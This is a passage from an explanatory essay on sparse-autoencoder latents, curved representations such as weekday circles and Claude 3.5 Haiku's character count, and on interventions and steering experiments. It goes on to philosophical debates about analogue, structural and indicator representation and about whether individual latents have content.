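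They also trained SAEs on artificial data with 80 features in unrelated directions in 32 dimensions and 20 features whose directions all lay in one plane. Each training vector was the sum of eight features at equal strength. Across seeds, the SAEs nearly always recovered the 80 unrelated features, but the features in the plane had a reappearance rate of about 0.25.

This experiment comes close to testing the anchoring hypothesis, but its data did not form a circle. The plane contained a finite set of feature directions, and several features could be present in the same vector, so their sums scattered across the plane. Rotation alone may not explain the low rate. If each SAE had four or more evenly spaced latents in the plane, every latent would have a partner within 45° in every other SAE, close enough to pass the 0.7 threshold. The SAEs may have had fewer latents there, or their latents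 may have mixed the plane with other features.

### How the SAE type affects agreement

Both seed studies found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on GPT-2 with the same dictionary size, and the rows below have similar numbers of active latents. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels, an idea related to Matryoshka SAEs.

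| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable type of SAE also has the least accurate reconstruction, but accuracy doesn't account for the whole difference in stability. An L1 SAE with 91 active latents and a TopK SAE with 32 each explained about 86% of the variance, but 76% of the L1 SAE's latents were stable, compared with 62% of the TopK SAE's.

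The circle calculation suggests one reason. Once a TopK SAE can reconstruct the circle exactly, many different arrangements of its latents have the same loss, and the starting weights could determine which one training reaches. An L1 penalty favours even spacing, so only the rotation is left undetermined. The study also found that TopK SAEs became less stable as the number of active latents rose, as expected if a looser limit allows more equivalent solutions.

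This matters for the character-count result because the crosscoder has a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder. The ranges might be less consistent across TopK dictionaries of different sizes. Researchers could use Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs to check the effect of size in another model, but not the effect of the seed. Its developers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed.

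Stability also depends partly on what researchers select for. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Researchers can therefore get a reproducible dictionary with little loss of explained variance, but when latents are selected for recurrence, their reproducibility is weaker evidence that they correspond to units in the network.

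### How a match can hide a shift

The usual matching rule is poorly suited to finding arbitrary cuts. Suppose two SAEs each place seven evenly spaced latents on a flat circle centred on the origin, with one set rotated half a step from the other. Every boundary in one SAE falls in the middle of a piece in the other, so the boundaries disagree as much as possible. Yet each latent is only about 26° from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.90, so all seven would count as matches at a threshold of 0.7. With twenty-four latents in each SAE, the similarity would be at least 0.99.

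The weekday circles in GPT-2 and Mistral are even harder to test this way because they resemble cones, and the direction the latents share makes them all more similar. A curve that bends through more dimensions, such as the one for character count, would usually reveal a shift more clearly. Boundaries can therefore move freely on some curves even when a seed study finds high stability, and low stability can come from latents unrelated to curves.

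Comparing tuning curves, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the three dictionary sizes, is more informative. One could quantify the comparison by measuring the distance from each latent's peak to the nearest peak in the other dictionary and dividing it by the spacing between neighbouring peaks. If the two dictionaries had the same number of evenly spaced latents, the average would be about 0.25 for a random offset between their peaks and near zero if the peaks were in the same positions. Making this measurement on dictionaries trained with different seeds would directly test the anchoring hypothesis.

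Latents with the same range might still affect the network differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends checking matched latents by their effect on the network's output as well as by the similarity of their decoder directions. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of matched pairs that passed this output test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

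## Interventions: what the network itself uses

Even if every dictionary divided a curve in the same places, the network might not use those divisions. Researchers test what it uses by changing an activation vector partway through the computation and observing the effect on the output. If moving the vector along a curve changes the answer in the expected way, later layers must depend on the vector's position on the curve. Most of these tests move the vector along a whole curve or delete the subspace containing the curve, so the role of a single latent remains largely untested.

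### Changing the day in modular arithmetic

Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". These are modular arithmetic problems, in which counting starts again after the last day or month. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143.

The researchers then tried to make the models answer as if the prompt had named a different day or month. For weekdays, they changed the vector at the token for the starting day:

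1. They reduced the vectors to their five main principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a circle, so that day $\alpha$, numbered from 0 to 6, landed near $(\cos 2\pi\alpha/7,\ \sin 2\pi\alpha/7)$.
2. They replaced the vector's two circle coordinates with those of another day.
3. They set the rest of the vector to its average over all the prompts, which removed any other trace of the original day.

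They measured success by the difference between the model's scores (logits) for the original answer and the new one. In early layers, changing the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components and leaving the rest of the vector unchanged, probably because the rest still carried information about the original day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token.

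Engels and colleagues also intervened in the plane they had found by grouping weekday latents in layer 8 of Mistral. Changing the day in this plane gave an average logit difference of −2.01, or odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the new answer. A circle fitted directly to the activation vectors gave −2.58, or about 13 to 1. But the plane from the latents transferred better between layers. At layer 6 it gave −2.32, while the circle fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect there.

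The weekday latents together therefore identify a plane that the network uses. But the researchers changed the position in the plane and did not test the latents one by one, so a dictionary whose latents pointed in other directions within the same plane would have given the same result.

In a further test on Mistral, they placed the vector at points throughout the disc, inside and outside the circle, and recorded the model's top answer. The answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle represents the day. This does not show that the angle is continuous, because with only seven possible answers, a map of the top answer must divide into a few regions even if the network distinguishes every angle.

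### Reading the month and adding to it

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B calculates six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It does not rotate half a turn around the circle of months. The components that compute the sum have periods of 2, 5 or 10, which suit ordinary decimal addition, rather than 12.

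This is compatible with the earlier interventions, which changed the starting month before the model did the sum. The network could read the month's number from the circle and then add with a general mechanism, in which case the circle would not determine how the sum is calculated.

### Removing and replacing the character count

Gurnee and colleagues deleted the character-count subspace from one early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku and measured the loss, which rises when the model predicts the next token less well. For comparison, they deleted a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Deleting the character-count subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

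Deleting a subspace can also damage unrelated features that share it through superposition. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this is less likely here because the count is active at nearly every token, which leaves little room for other features to share its subspace. The deletion caused only narrow damage, which supports their argument.

They also tried a more precise change. One prompt, wrapped at 50 characters, ends 42 characters into a line, just before the word "aluminum". The word does not fit, so Haiku gives a line break a probability of 0.79. The researchers subtracted the average vector for a count of 42 and added the average for another count $c$:

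$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

The intervention covered the last two tokens in three adjacent early layers, with the count at the earlier token kept six lower to match. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the vector was enough to change Haiku's prediction of a line break. Haiku therefore uses the position on the curve to predict line breaks. The intervention changes the activations of several latents together, so it does not isolate the contribution of any one of them.

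The researchers also disrupted the count by changing the text. The relevant attention heads, which move information between tokens, normally attend to the previous line break, but they can also attend to "@@", a string that marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones mostly resembled code.

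The network also comes to use the curve as it forms. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small model to break lines at a fixed width. Early in training, deleting the count subspace made no difference, but as the curve formed, the same deletion increasingly raised the loss and suppressed line breaks.

However, a model can perform better without a more regular curve. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares two ways of training a model further. Training that shaped the geometry of the count reduced the line-breaking error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while training directly on line breaks reduced it to 4.6. The geometric training raised the $R^2$ of the fit between the model's vectors and a fixed helix from 0.18 to 0.34, but the direct training raised it only to 0.19.

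### How attention heads compare the count with the line width

The count alone does not determine where a line should break, because documents have different widths. Haiku represents the width of a line at the line-break token, on another curve, and uses attention heads to compare the two. A head multiplies the current token's vector by a matrix $W_Q$ and an earlier token's vector by a matrix $W_K$. The dot product of the results determines how strongly the head attends to the earlier token. If $c_i$ is the direction for a count of $i$ and $w_k$ is the direction for a width of $k$, the score is

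$$s = (W_Q c_i)\cdot(W_K w_k).$$

Gurnee and colleagues call the heads that make this comparison boundary heads. The comparison proceeds as follows:

1. Before the head acts, each count is most similar to the width with the same number, but only weakly, with a cosine of at most about 0.25.
2. The head's matrices rotate one curve relative to the other. Each count then lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width, with a cosine near 1.
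3. The score therefore peaks when the count is a little below the width, and the head attends to the previous line break.
4. The head's output tells later layers that the end of the line is near.

A random head in the same layer showed almost no such alignment. The same rotation works for every width, so Haiku does not need separate rules for 50-character and 80-character lines.

A simplified version shows why rotation makes this possible. Put the count at angle $\omega i$ on a circle and the width at angle $\omega k$, and let the head rotate one relative to the other by $\omega\delta$. The score becomes

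$$s = \cos\big(\omega(k-i-\delta)\big).$$

It depends only on $k-i$, the number of characters remaining, and peaks when that number equals the offset $\delta$. The real curves bend through more dimensions but work the same way.

### Why one head is not enough

The cosine is symmetric about its peak, so a head with an offset of 11 would respond equally to 5 and 17 characters remaining. One of the boundary heads in Haiku does fail to distinguish these two numbers. Other heads in the same layer have different offsets, so they respond differently to 5 and 17.

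In the layer that Gurnee and colleagues examined most closely, the first head's output changed most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remained. The second head's output changed most at 10 to 20 characters, and the third's at 5 to 15. Each head's output moved almost along a straight line, but together the outputs traced a two-dimensional curve with evenly spaced positions. Deleting the subspace containing this curve again harmed mainly the prediction of line breaks, and substituting a different number of characters remaining changed whether Haiku predicted a line break.

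Haiku builds the character-count curve in a similar way. Five heads in the first layer each write along a nearly straight ray, and the sum of their outputs is curved. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate. The network therefore assembles its curves from the outputs of attention heads. Nothing in the study suggests that these outputs correspond one to one with the crosscoder's ten latents.

### Why a straight line would fail

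Suppose the count and the width each lay along a straight line, with $c_i = iu$ and $w_k = kv$. The score would be

$$s = ik\,(W_Q u)\cdot(W_K v).$$

For a given width, this rises or falls steadily as the count increases. It has no peak near the end of the line, and shifting the lines away from the origin would not create one. Rotation helps only when the positions differ in direction.

This argument applies to comparing two numbers through an attention score. Other operations can use straight lines. For example, a network could copy the width to the current token and subtract the count from it. Haiku's last step is close to this. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature, and a flat boundary separates cases where the word fits from cases where it does not. Gurnee and colleagues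 derived such a boundary from average vectors and tested it on individual tokens, where it scored 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### The same head as a table of latents

The rotating curve is only one way to describe a boundary head. Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the mechanism through latents. The strongest pair consisted of a latent for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters and a latent for a current count of 35 to 50. Leaving out constants, if the count vector is $\sum_a f_a d_a$ and the width vector is $\sum_b g_b e_b$, the score is

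$$s = \sum_{a,b} f_a g_b\,(W_Q d_a)\cdot(W_K e_b).$$

The head then amounts to a table with one number for each pair of latents, so ten latents for the count and ten for the width would need 100 numbers. Apart from reconstruction error, the table gives the same attention scores as the rotation, so changing the head's inputs cannot show which description is right.

The rotation is a simpler description than the table, and it explains the pattern in the numbers. Gurnee and colleagues call the table's extra complexity a "complexity tax". The table also depends on the dictionary, so every number in it could change if another dictionary placed its latents half a step along the curve, even though the head stayed the same. This favours treating the curve as the unit that the head uses.

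The latents still helped the researchers find the mechanism. The researchers had first tried without the latents and made little progress, partly because they had not realized that the model represents count and width separately.

### Steering along a curve or across it

Researchers also intervene to steer a model by pushing its activation vectors towards a desired behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues moved vectors in Llama 3.1 8B from the average for one weekday to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's next-token probabilities changed smoothly. The team saw similar changes when the model named colours from numerical codes or described temperatures.

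Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared two routes between such averages in the same model, using questions about days, months, letters and ages. One route followed a smooth curve fitted through all the averages, and the other was a straight line. Probability shifted from each value to its neighbour in order along the curve, but often jumped between values that were not neighbours along the straight line. Near the straight line's midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any of the values.

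To measure this, the researchers fitted a second curve through the output probabilities that the model produces without intervention. They then added up how far the steered outputs strayed from it. Lower values mean more natural outputs:

| Variable | Steering along the curve | Steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
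| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also worked backwards, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activation vectors that would produce it. For weekdays, these vectors matched the fitted curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage on a different task, in which a model reads numbers drawn from a bell curve and predicts the next one. Steering in a straight line towards another mean pushed the predictions far from the intended distribution, while steering along the manifold kept them much closer.

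These results show that the region between two points on a curve affects how the model behaves, and that following the curve often works better than taking a straight line. They provide less evidence about individual latents, because the straight lines ran between two averages and at least ended on the curve.

### Steering with one latent

A common way to steer with an SAE is to clamp one latent, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value. On a curve, this can easily produce a vector unlike any the network normally has. Suppose each weekday latent points at its own day on a circle of radius 1, and the vector is at Monday. Adding the Wednesday latent's direction at strength 1 gives a vector that points at Tuesday and is 25% too long. At strength 3, the vector is almost three times the right length and still 19° short of Wednesday.

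Switching off the Monday latent at the same time would put the vector exactly on Wednesday. The intervention in this example therefore fails because it leaves the other latents unchanged. Changing the whole latent family together could move the vector along the curve.

Bhalla and colleagues likewise suggest that steering with individual latents often fails because it pushes vectors off a manifold, which would explain earlier disappointing results. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), however, also steers by clamping a latent and claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The two claims are compatible if the successful latents represent concepts that do not lie on a curve.

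A direct test would compare three changes to the same vectors: clamping one latent, adjusting its whole family together, and moving along the fitted curve. If the last two had the same effects and the first had different effects, the family would be a better unit for steering than the single latent.

### Steps between the days

Smooth changes in the output do not show that the network treats a curve as continuous. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 of 32, where the vectors already nearly determine the output. Moving between two separate states at that layer could also shift probability gradually from one answer to the other.

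Gupta and colleagues instead moved the weekday vector around the circle at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, so that most of the network could respond. The output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. The same movement around the circle changed late layers 3.7 times as much between days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. The steps were smaller but still present when the researchers excluded day names from the output. When they used prompts from Wurgaft and colleagues, steering early again produced steps, but steering late produced a smooth change.

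They also tested whether the spaces between days represent times of day, as Engels and colleagues had suggested after seeing "very late on Monday" move towards Tuesday. Clock times shifted the vectors in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the vectors by similar amounts.

The researchers then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday vector halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance in a direction off the circle that is associated with early and late times changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but mostly outside the weekday circle.

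When a prompt was less definite about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the vector generally moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed in line with one of the days, rather than moving into the space between two days.

This is good evidence that the weekday circle works more like seven states than a continuous scale. If so, seven weekday latents would not be an arbitrary way to divide it. Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody fully understands why some regions are less sensitive, and that weekdays are especially likely to look discrete because there are only seven. They leave continuously varying concepts to future work.

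Character count would be a useful case to test next. Gurnee and colleagues substituted average activations computed at whole character counts. Their result shows that Haiku uses position on the curve, but it doesn't show how Haiku responds between the peaks of neighbouring latents. If later layers were least sensitive at the ten latents' peaks and most sensitive between them, the latents would correspond to states that the network treats differently. If sensitivity changed gradually along the curve, with no dips at the peaks, the divisions would more likely come from the dictionary.

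## What kind of representation a curve is

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its position on the character-count curve to decide where to break a line. Philosophers describe representations that work roughly like this as analogue, magnitude or structural, but a curve can fit one of these categories and not another.

### Analogue representation without continuity

People often use "analogue" to mean continuous, an idea Nelson Goodman made precise in *Languages of Art* (1968). He defined an analogue system as one in which there is a third symbol between any two, and the same is true of the things the symbols stand for. An ideal mercury thermometer is analogue because between any two heights of the column there is another height, which stands for another temperature. The character count does not meet this definition, since no line has 42.5 characters for a vector between those for 42 and 43 to represent.

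Fred Dretske drew the distinction differently in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). On his account, a signal carries a piece of information in digital form if it carries nothing more specific about the same thing, and in analogue form if it does. The sentence "there is coffee in the cup" carries that fact digitally, but a photograph of the cup carries it in analogue form because it also shows how much coffee there is. Similarly, a vector on the count curve carries in analogue form the information that a line has more than 30 characters, because it also indicates roughly how many more. By the time Haiku predicts a line break, it has kept little beyond the fact that the next word does not fit. But Dretske's distinction applies to individual pieces of information, and the same signal can carry one piece digitally and another in analogue form, so the distinction doesn't classify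 the curve as a whole.

Maley (2009), in *Analog and Digital, Continuous and Discrete*, rejected the link between analogue representation and continuity. A clock's second hand can move in separate ticks and still be analogue. On his account, a representation is analogue if one of its physical magnitudes rises and falls with the quantity it represents. His later summary, *Structural and Analog Representation*, compares two thermometers. A column of liquid that stands for 74 degrees is taller than one that stands for 73, while the numeral "74" is only a different string of digits from "73".

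The history of computing supports him. Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, points to analogue computers that worked in discrete steps. In an article for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, he describes a component whose rotating hands opened and closed circuits, producing a voltage that changed in sudden jumps. The computer still represented the number six by six volts.

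Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, gives an exact definition. An analogue representation has some property $P$ whose amount depends on the represented quantity $Q$ through a function $f$ that never reverses the order:

$$q_1 \le q_2 \;\Rightarrow\; f(q_1) \le f(q_2).$$

Several values of $Q$ may share one value of $P$. The resolution is the smallest change in $Q$ that shows up in $P$. A clock that ticks once a second has a resolution of one second.

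Whole-number counts fit this definition because the curve only has to keep them in order. $P$ could be the vector's position along the best straight readout direction, which follows the count closely. The average vectors for 42 and 43 characters may differ, but the typical error is about 5 characters, so the correct count can't be reliably determined from a single vector.

Distance along the curve is a less convincing candidate. Even if the vectors for the 150 counts were scattered at random, one could join them in numerical order to make a path whose length rises with the count. Maley discusses a similar trick, in which 0, 1 and 2 °C correspond to heights of 12, 44 and 5 cm. Anyone can invent a relation that puts these heights in the order of the temperatures, but heights already have their own order, from shorter to taller. The count curve also has some order that doesn't depend on a researcher's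 labels, because neighbouring counts have similar vectors. However, similarity alone gives the order only over short distances, since vectors for more distant counts become similar again.

In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, a latent for years ending in 7 responds similarly to 1917 and 1987, as if it detected only the final digit. If the network relied only on a final digit and a decade, its representation of years would be closer to the numeral "74" than to the column of liquid.

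### Weber's law and the widening ranges

Psychologists use "analogue magnitude representation" for the approximate sense of number, duration and distance that people share with many animals. Jacob Beck introduced the idea to philosophers in a 2015 article. According to Clarke and Beck's *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*, the orthodox view is that the number sense represents number itself, although critics have recently questioned this.

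The usual evidence for such representations is Weber's law. If $\Delta S$ is the smallest difference that someone can notice from a starting magnitude $S$, then

$$\frac{\Delta S}{S} = k,$$

where $k$ is a constant. With $k = 0.1$, a person could tell 20 from 22 and 100 from 110, but not 100 from 102. The law concerns ratios, so 20 and 25 should be as easy to tell apart as 120 and 150.

Moyer and Landauer found in 1967 that people choose the larger of two written digits faster when the numbers are further apart. The digits are perfectly legible, so blurred senses cannot fully explain the effect in people. Haiku's count is similarly approximate, even though each token has an exact length and a simple program could add the lengths without error.

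Gurnee and colleagues reasonably compare the widening receptive fields to animals' sense of number. Under Weber's law, however, the widths should grow in proportion to the count, and the two ranges they mention do not fit this well. The latents for 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters are centred at 45 and 55, a ratio of about 1.22. If both belong to the family of ten, the same ratio separates all neighbouring centres, and the last centre is at 150, then the first would be at about 25. With widths proportional to the centres, none of the ten would respond to a line shorter than about 19 characters. The ranges are rough, but they suggest that the fields widen more slowly than Weber's law predicts.

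The widening could be slower because the length of each token contributes an independent error to the count. The total error would then grow with the square root of the number of tokens, so a line four times as long would have twice the error, whereas Weber's law predicts four times the error. Measuring the probes' error at each count would distinguish these two patterns. A better comparison with animals would also test whether Haiku's line-breaking errors grow with line width.

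Whatever the result, the curve could still be analogue in Maley's sense. Weber's law describes how precision varies along a scale, and an analogue scale can be equally precise throughout. A thermometer, for example, is analogue even though it distinguishes 20 from 21 degrees as well as 90 from 91.

### Why a weekday is not a magnitude

A line of 60 characters has more characters than a line of 40, but the days of the week form a cycle, so they have no order in which each day exceeds the one before it. If they did, Tuesday would exceed Monday, Wednesday would exceed Tuesday, and so on around the week until Monday exceeded itself.

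The days have a cyclic order instead, which relates three days at a time. Going forward from Monday, one reaches Tuesday before Friday. Numbering the days from 0 to 6, the rule for three different days $a$, $b$ and $c$ is

$$[a,b,c] \iff (b-a) \bmod 7 < (c-a) \bmod 7.$$

The rule gives the same answer wherever the numbering starts. A circle preserves this order and keeps neighbouring days close together. On a circle of radius 1 with seven evenly spaced points, days one, two and three steps apart are at distances of about 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95. On a straight line from Monday to Sunday, those two days would be furthest apart even though they are neighbours in the weekly cycle.

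The distances between days on the circle don't determine which direction is later, because reversing the order of the days would leave every distance unchanged. To complete "Two days from Monday is", a network also needs a way to tell forward from backward.

Some magnitudes apply to weekdays. One is the number of days since a fixed date, whose remainder after division by seven gives the day of the week. Another is how strongly a text concerns Tuesday, which the length of the vector may represent. A third is closeness to a particular day. If Monday lies on the horizontal axis, the horizontal coordinate is 1 for Monday, about 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday, so it falls with distance from Monday in either direction. Maley counts a similar case as analogue, in which a neuron fires fastest for a line at one angle and more slowly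 as the line rotates away. One coordinate of the circle can therefore be an analogue representation of closeness to Monday, although the day itself is not a magnitude. Rotating the axes would make the same coordinate track closeness to another point on the circle.

Hue and the months are cyclic too. But a circular plot isn't enough to show that a variable is cyclic. GPT-2's latents for the years of the twentieth century form a circle in calendar order, even though 1900 does not follow 1999.

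### Points and arcs as determinates

Philosophers call colour a determinable and red one of its determinates, meaning that red is a specific way of being coloured. The terms are relative, so red is also a determinable, with scarlet as one of its determinates. The terms apply to both magnitudes and cyclic variables, and they can also describe the ranges between a whole curve and a single point.

*The Determinable-Determinate Relation* (Funkhouser, 2006) treats a determinable as a space whose dimensions are the ways its determinates can differ, such as hue, saturation and brightness for colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* explains that the whole space corresponds to the determinable, each point to a fully specific determinate, and each region to something in between. The dimensions can be continuous or discrete. For character count, the space is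 the row of possible counts, 42 is a point, and "between 35 and 55" is a region. The curve of activation vectors is a map of this space, with an arc for each range.

This framework separates two kinds of feature splitting. A determinate is more specific than its determinable in the same respect, without adding an independent property, as scarlet is a more specific colour than red. Likewise, "between 35 and 45 characters" is a determinate of "between 35 and 55". But "between 20 and 45 characters in a document with long lines" isn't a determinate of the count, because it adds a separate fact about line width.

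The framework doesn't determine how to divide the space, since 35 to 55 and 38 to 58 are both regions of it. Overlapping ranges also don't form an ordinary level of determinates, because determinates at the same level normally exclude one another. A line of 50 characters falls within both 35 to 55 and 45 to 65, whereas nothing is both red and blue all over. Philosophers also disagree about whether analogue representations have natural parts. Clarke argues that analogue representations in the mind do have privileged constituents, using the number sense as his main example.

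Some ranges might still matter because of their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a pigeon that pecks at anything red. When it pecks at a scarlet patch, the redness seems to explain the peck better than the exact shade. Similarly, the word "aluminum" needs nine characters including its space, so in a document 50 characters wide it doesn't fit if the count is at least 42, whatever the exact count is. Gurnee and colleagues pair this prompt with one in which the next word is "tin", which needs only four characters, so the threshold moves to 47. In a document 80 characters wide, the threshold for "aluminum" would be 72. The ranges that affect line breaking therefore change with the word and the width, and no fixed set of arcs matches them all.

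A vector may also represent something less specific than a point. The line has exactly 42 characters, but Haiku's vector may represent only "about 42". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar puzzle about an imagined speckled hen, which, unlike a real one, can have many spots without having an exact number of them.

### A structure or a row of detectors

Philosophers distinguish structural representations from detectors, or indicators. In a structural representation, relations among the parts mirror relations among the things represented, as distances on a map correspond to distances in the city. A detector, such as a smoke alarm, only signals that something is present. Maley argues that structural and analogue representation are the same thing, but he sets aside what makes something a representation at all.

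Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, argue that because resemblance is common, it counts as representation only when a system's success depends on it. In one of their examples, place cells in a rat's hippocampus fire at particular locations. Cells that tend to fire together correspond to places that are close together, so the pattern of joint firing forms a map. If distorting the map made the rat worse at finding food in proportion to the resemblance lost, the resemblance would be causally relevant to the rat's success.

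A thermostat, by contrast, works without relying on resemblance. Its metal strip bends further as the room warms, so its shapes do resemble the temperatures in their order. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine scrambling the shapes, so that the one for 33 °C is closer to the one for 17 °C than to the one for 34 °C. The thermostat would still work if each shape switched the furnace correctly, because its success depends on having a distinct response to each temperature.

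Haiku's character-count curve is more like the map. A boundary head can use a single rotation for every line width only because the count and width curves arrange their values in the same order with similar spacing. The order also limits the effect of noise. A small disturbance to the vector for 42 might make it look like 40 or 45, whereas on a scrambled curve it might look like 120.

Scrambling the count vectors in a trained network would disrupt line breaking even if the counts worked as separate detectors, because later layers would receive the wrong signal for each count. Scrambling alone is therefore not a fair test. The imagined thermostat avoids this problem because its connection to the furnace suits the new shapes. An equivalent experiment would scramble the count vectors in a small open model, retrain the later layers and measure how much performance returned. Full recovery with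 no extra capacity would suggest that the order of the vectors was incidental.

It is less clear that Llama 3.1 8B uses the circle of months as a structural representation. The model adds months as ordinary decimal numbers, so twelve distinct vectors in any arrangement might be enough for that calculation.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski give a second criterion, which is that a system can manipulate a structural representation when its target is absent, while a detector only reacts to its target. For example, a rat's place cells can fire in sequence while the rat sleeps or plans a route. Haiku's character count mostly reacts to the text, since the network computes it from the current line. But Haiku also compares the space remaining with the length of a word it has not yet written, which goes slightly beyond reacting. By this criterion, the count curve falls somewhere between a detector and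 a structural representation.

Nirshberg and Shapiro (2021) reply, in *Structural and Indicator Representations*, that structural representations and detectors differ only in degree. They imagine a spring scale that stretches by one centimetre for each added gram and stays still in between. Its lengths preserve the order of weights, though coarsely. A second spring moves only every two grams, another every four, and so on, until the last moves once, at 100 kilograms, and so works as a switch that detects heavy objects. Since no step in the series marks a change of kind, they conclude that a detector is a structural representation with very low resolution.

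A row of detectors can together represent an order that no single detector represents. Suppose ten detectors respond to overlapping ranges of character counts. If the first is often active together with the second, and the second with the third, but the first and third are rarely active together, the second belongs between them. Repeating this comparison recovers the order of the whole row from the overlaps alone, though not which end is the start. If detectors for the seven weekdays never overlapped, co-activation would not reveal the order of the week, so the order would have to come from the similarity of their vectors.

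A curve can have structure that the network doesn't use. Nirshberg and Shapiro discuss the philosopher Nicholas Shea's example of vervet monkeys, which give different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. The calls could be ordered by how high above the ground each predator usually is, but the monkeys don't use that order. Shea concludes that the set of calls is not a structural representation. Nirshberg and Shapiro agree about the set, but they count each individual call as a very coarse structural representation. Haiku's boundary heads, by contrast, use the order of the counts.

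## Arguments about whether a latent has content of its own

The boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku use the order of the character counts, which is good evidence that the curve as a whole represents the count. This does not show that each latent on the curve, such as the one that is active when a line is between 35 and 55 characters long, also represents something. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the state that does the representing, from its content, which is what the state represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes vehicles as parts of a system that interact causally with one another and eventually produce its behaviour. It treats the question of which states of a neural network are vehicles as open. The latent might therefore lack content because it has the wrong relation to the text, or because it is not a vehicle at all.

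Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the features SAEs find need not correspond to concepts. Some may correspond to whole propositions, some to attitudes such as goals, and some may not represent anything. The natural candidate for this latent's content is the proposition that the current line is between 35 and 55 characters long. Because a proposition can be true or false, a latent with this content could represent the line's length correctly or incorrectly.

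### Information and the disjunction problem

On the simplest theories, a state represents what it carries information about. In Dretske's 1981 account, a signal carries the information that P if the probability of P given the signal is 1. If the latent is active only when the line has between 35 and 55 characters, its activity carries the information that the line is in that range. It also carries the information that the line has more than 30 characters, but Dretske took the content to be the most specific information, which here is that the line has between 35 and 55.

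If carrying information is enough for content, the latent has content, but so does a probe for a range that no dictionary contains. Each of the 150 probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained also responds to a range of counts around its own, and a researcher could presumably train another to respond from 38 to 58. By this standard, there is no more reason to say that the model represents the latent's range than the range of any of these probes.

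Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that such theories also imply that a representation can never be wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains his objection, the disjunction problem, with a brain state that dogs normally cause. In poor light, a horse causes it too. We want to say that the state represents a dog and therefore misrepresents the horse. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and it is correct in both cases.

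Haiku's count is typically off by about 5 characters, so the latent will sometimes be active when the line has only 32 characters, just below the latent's range. That activation might be a mistake, or the latent might represent a slightly wider range that includes 32. Researchers determine the range by observing when the latent is active, so they cannot use it to decide which activations are mistakes.

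The string "@@" can draw Haiku's attention heads away from the last line break, which raises the same problem. If inserting it changes which count latents are active, they may now misrepresent the number of characters since the last line break, or they may correctly represent the number since the last line break or "@@", whichever came later. In a record of code changes, "@@" is a sensible place to start counting. Gurnee and colleagues call the effect a visual illusion, which assumes that the count starts at the line break. They found that it also misled Haiku when they asked it directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

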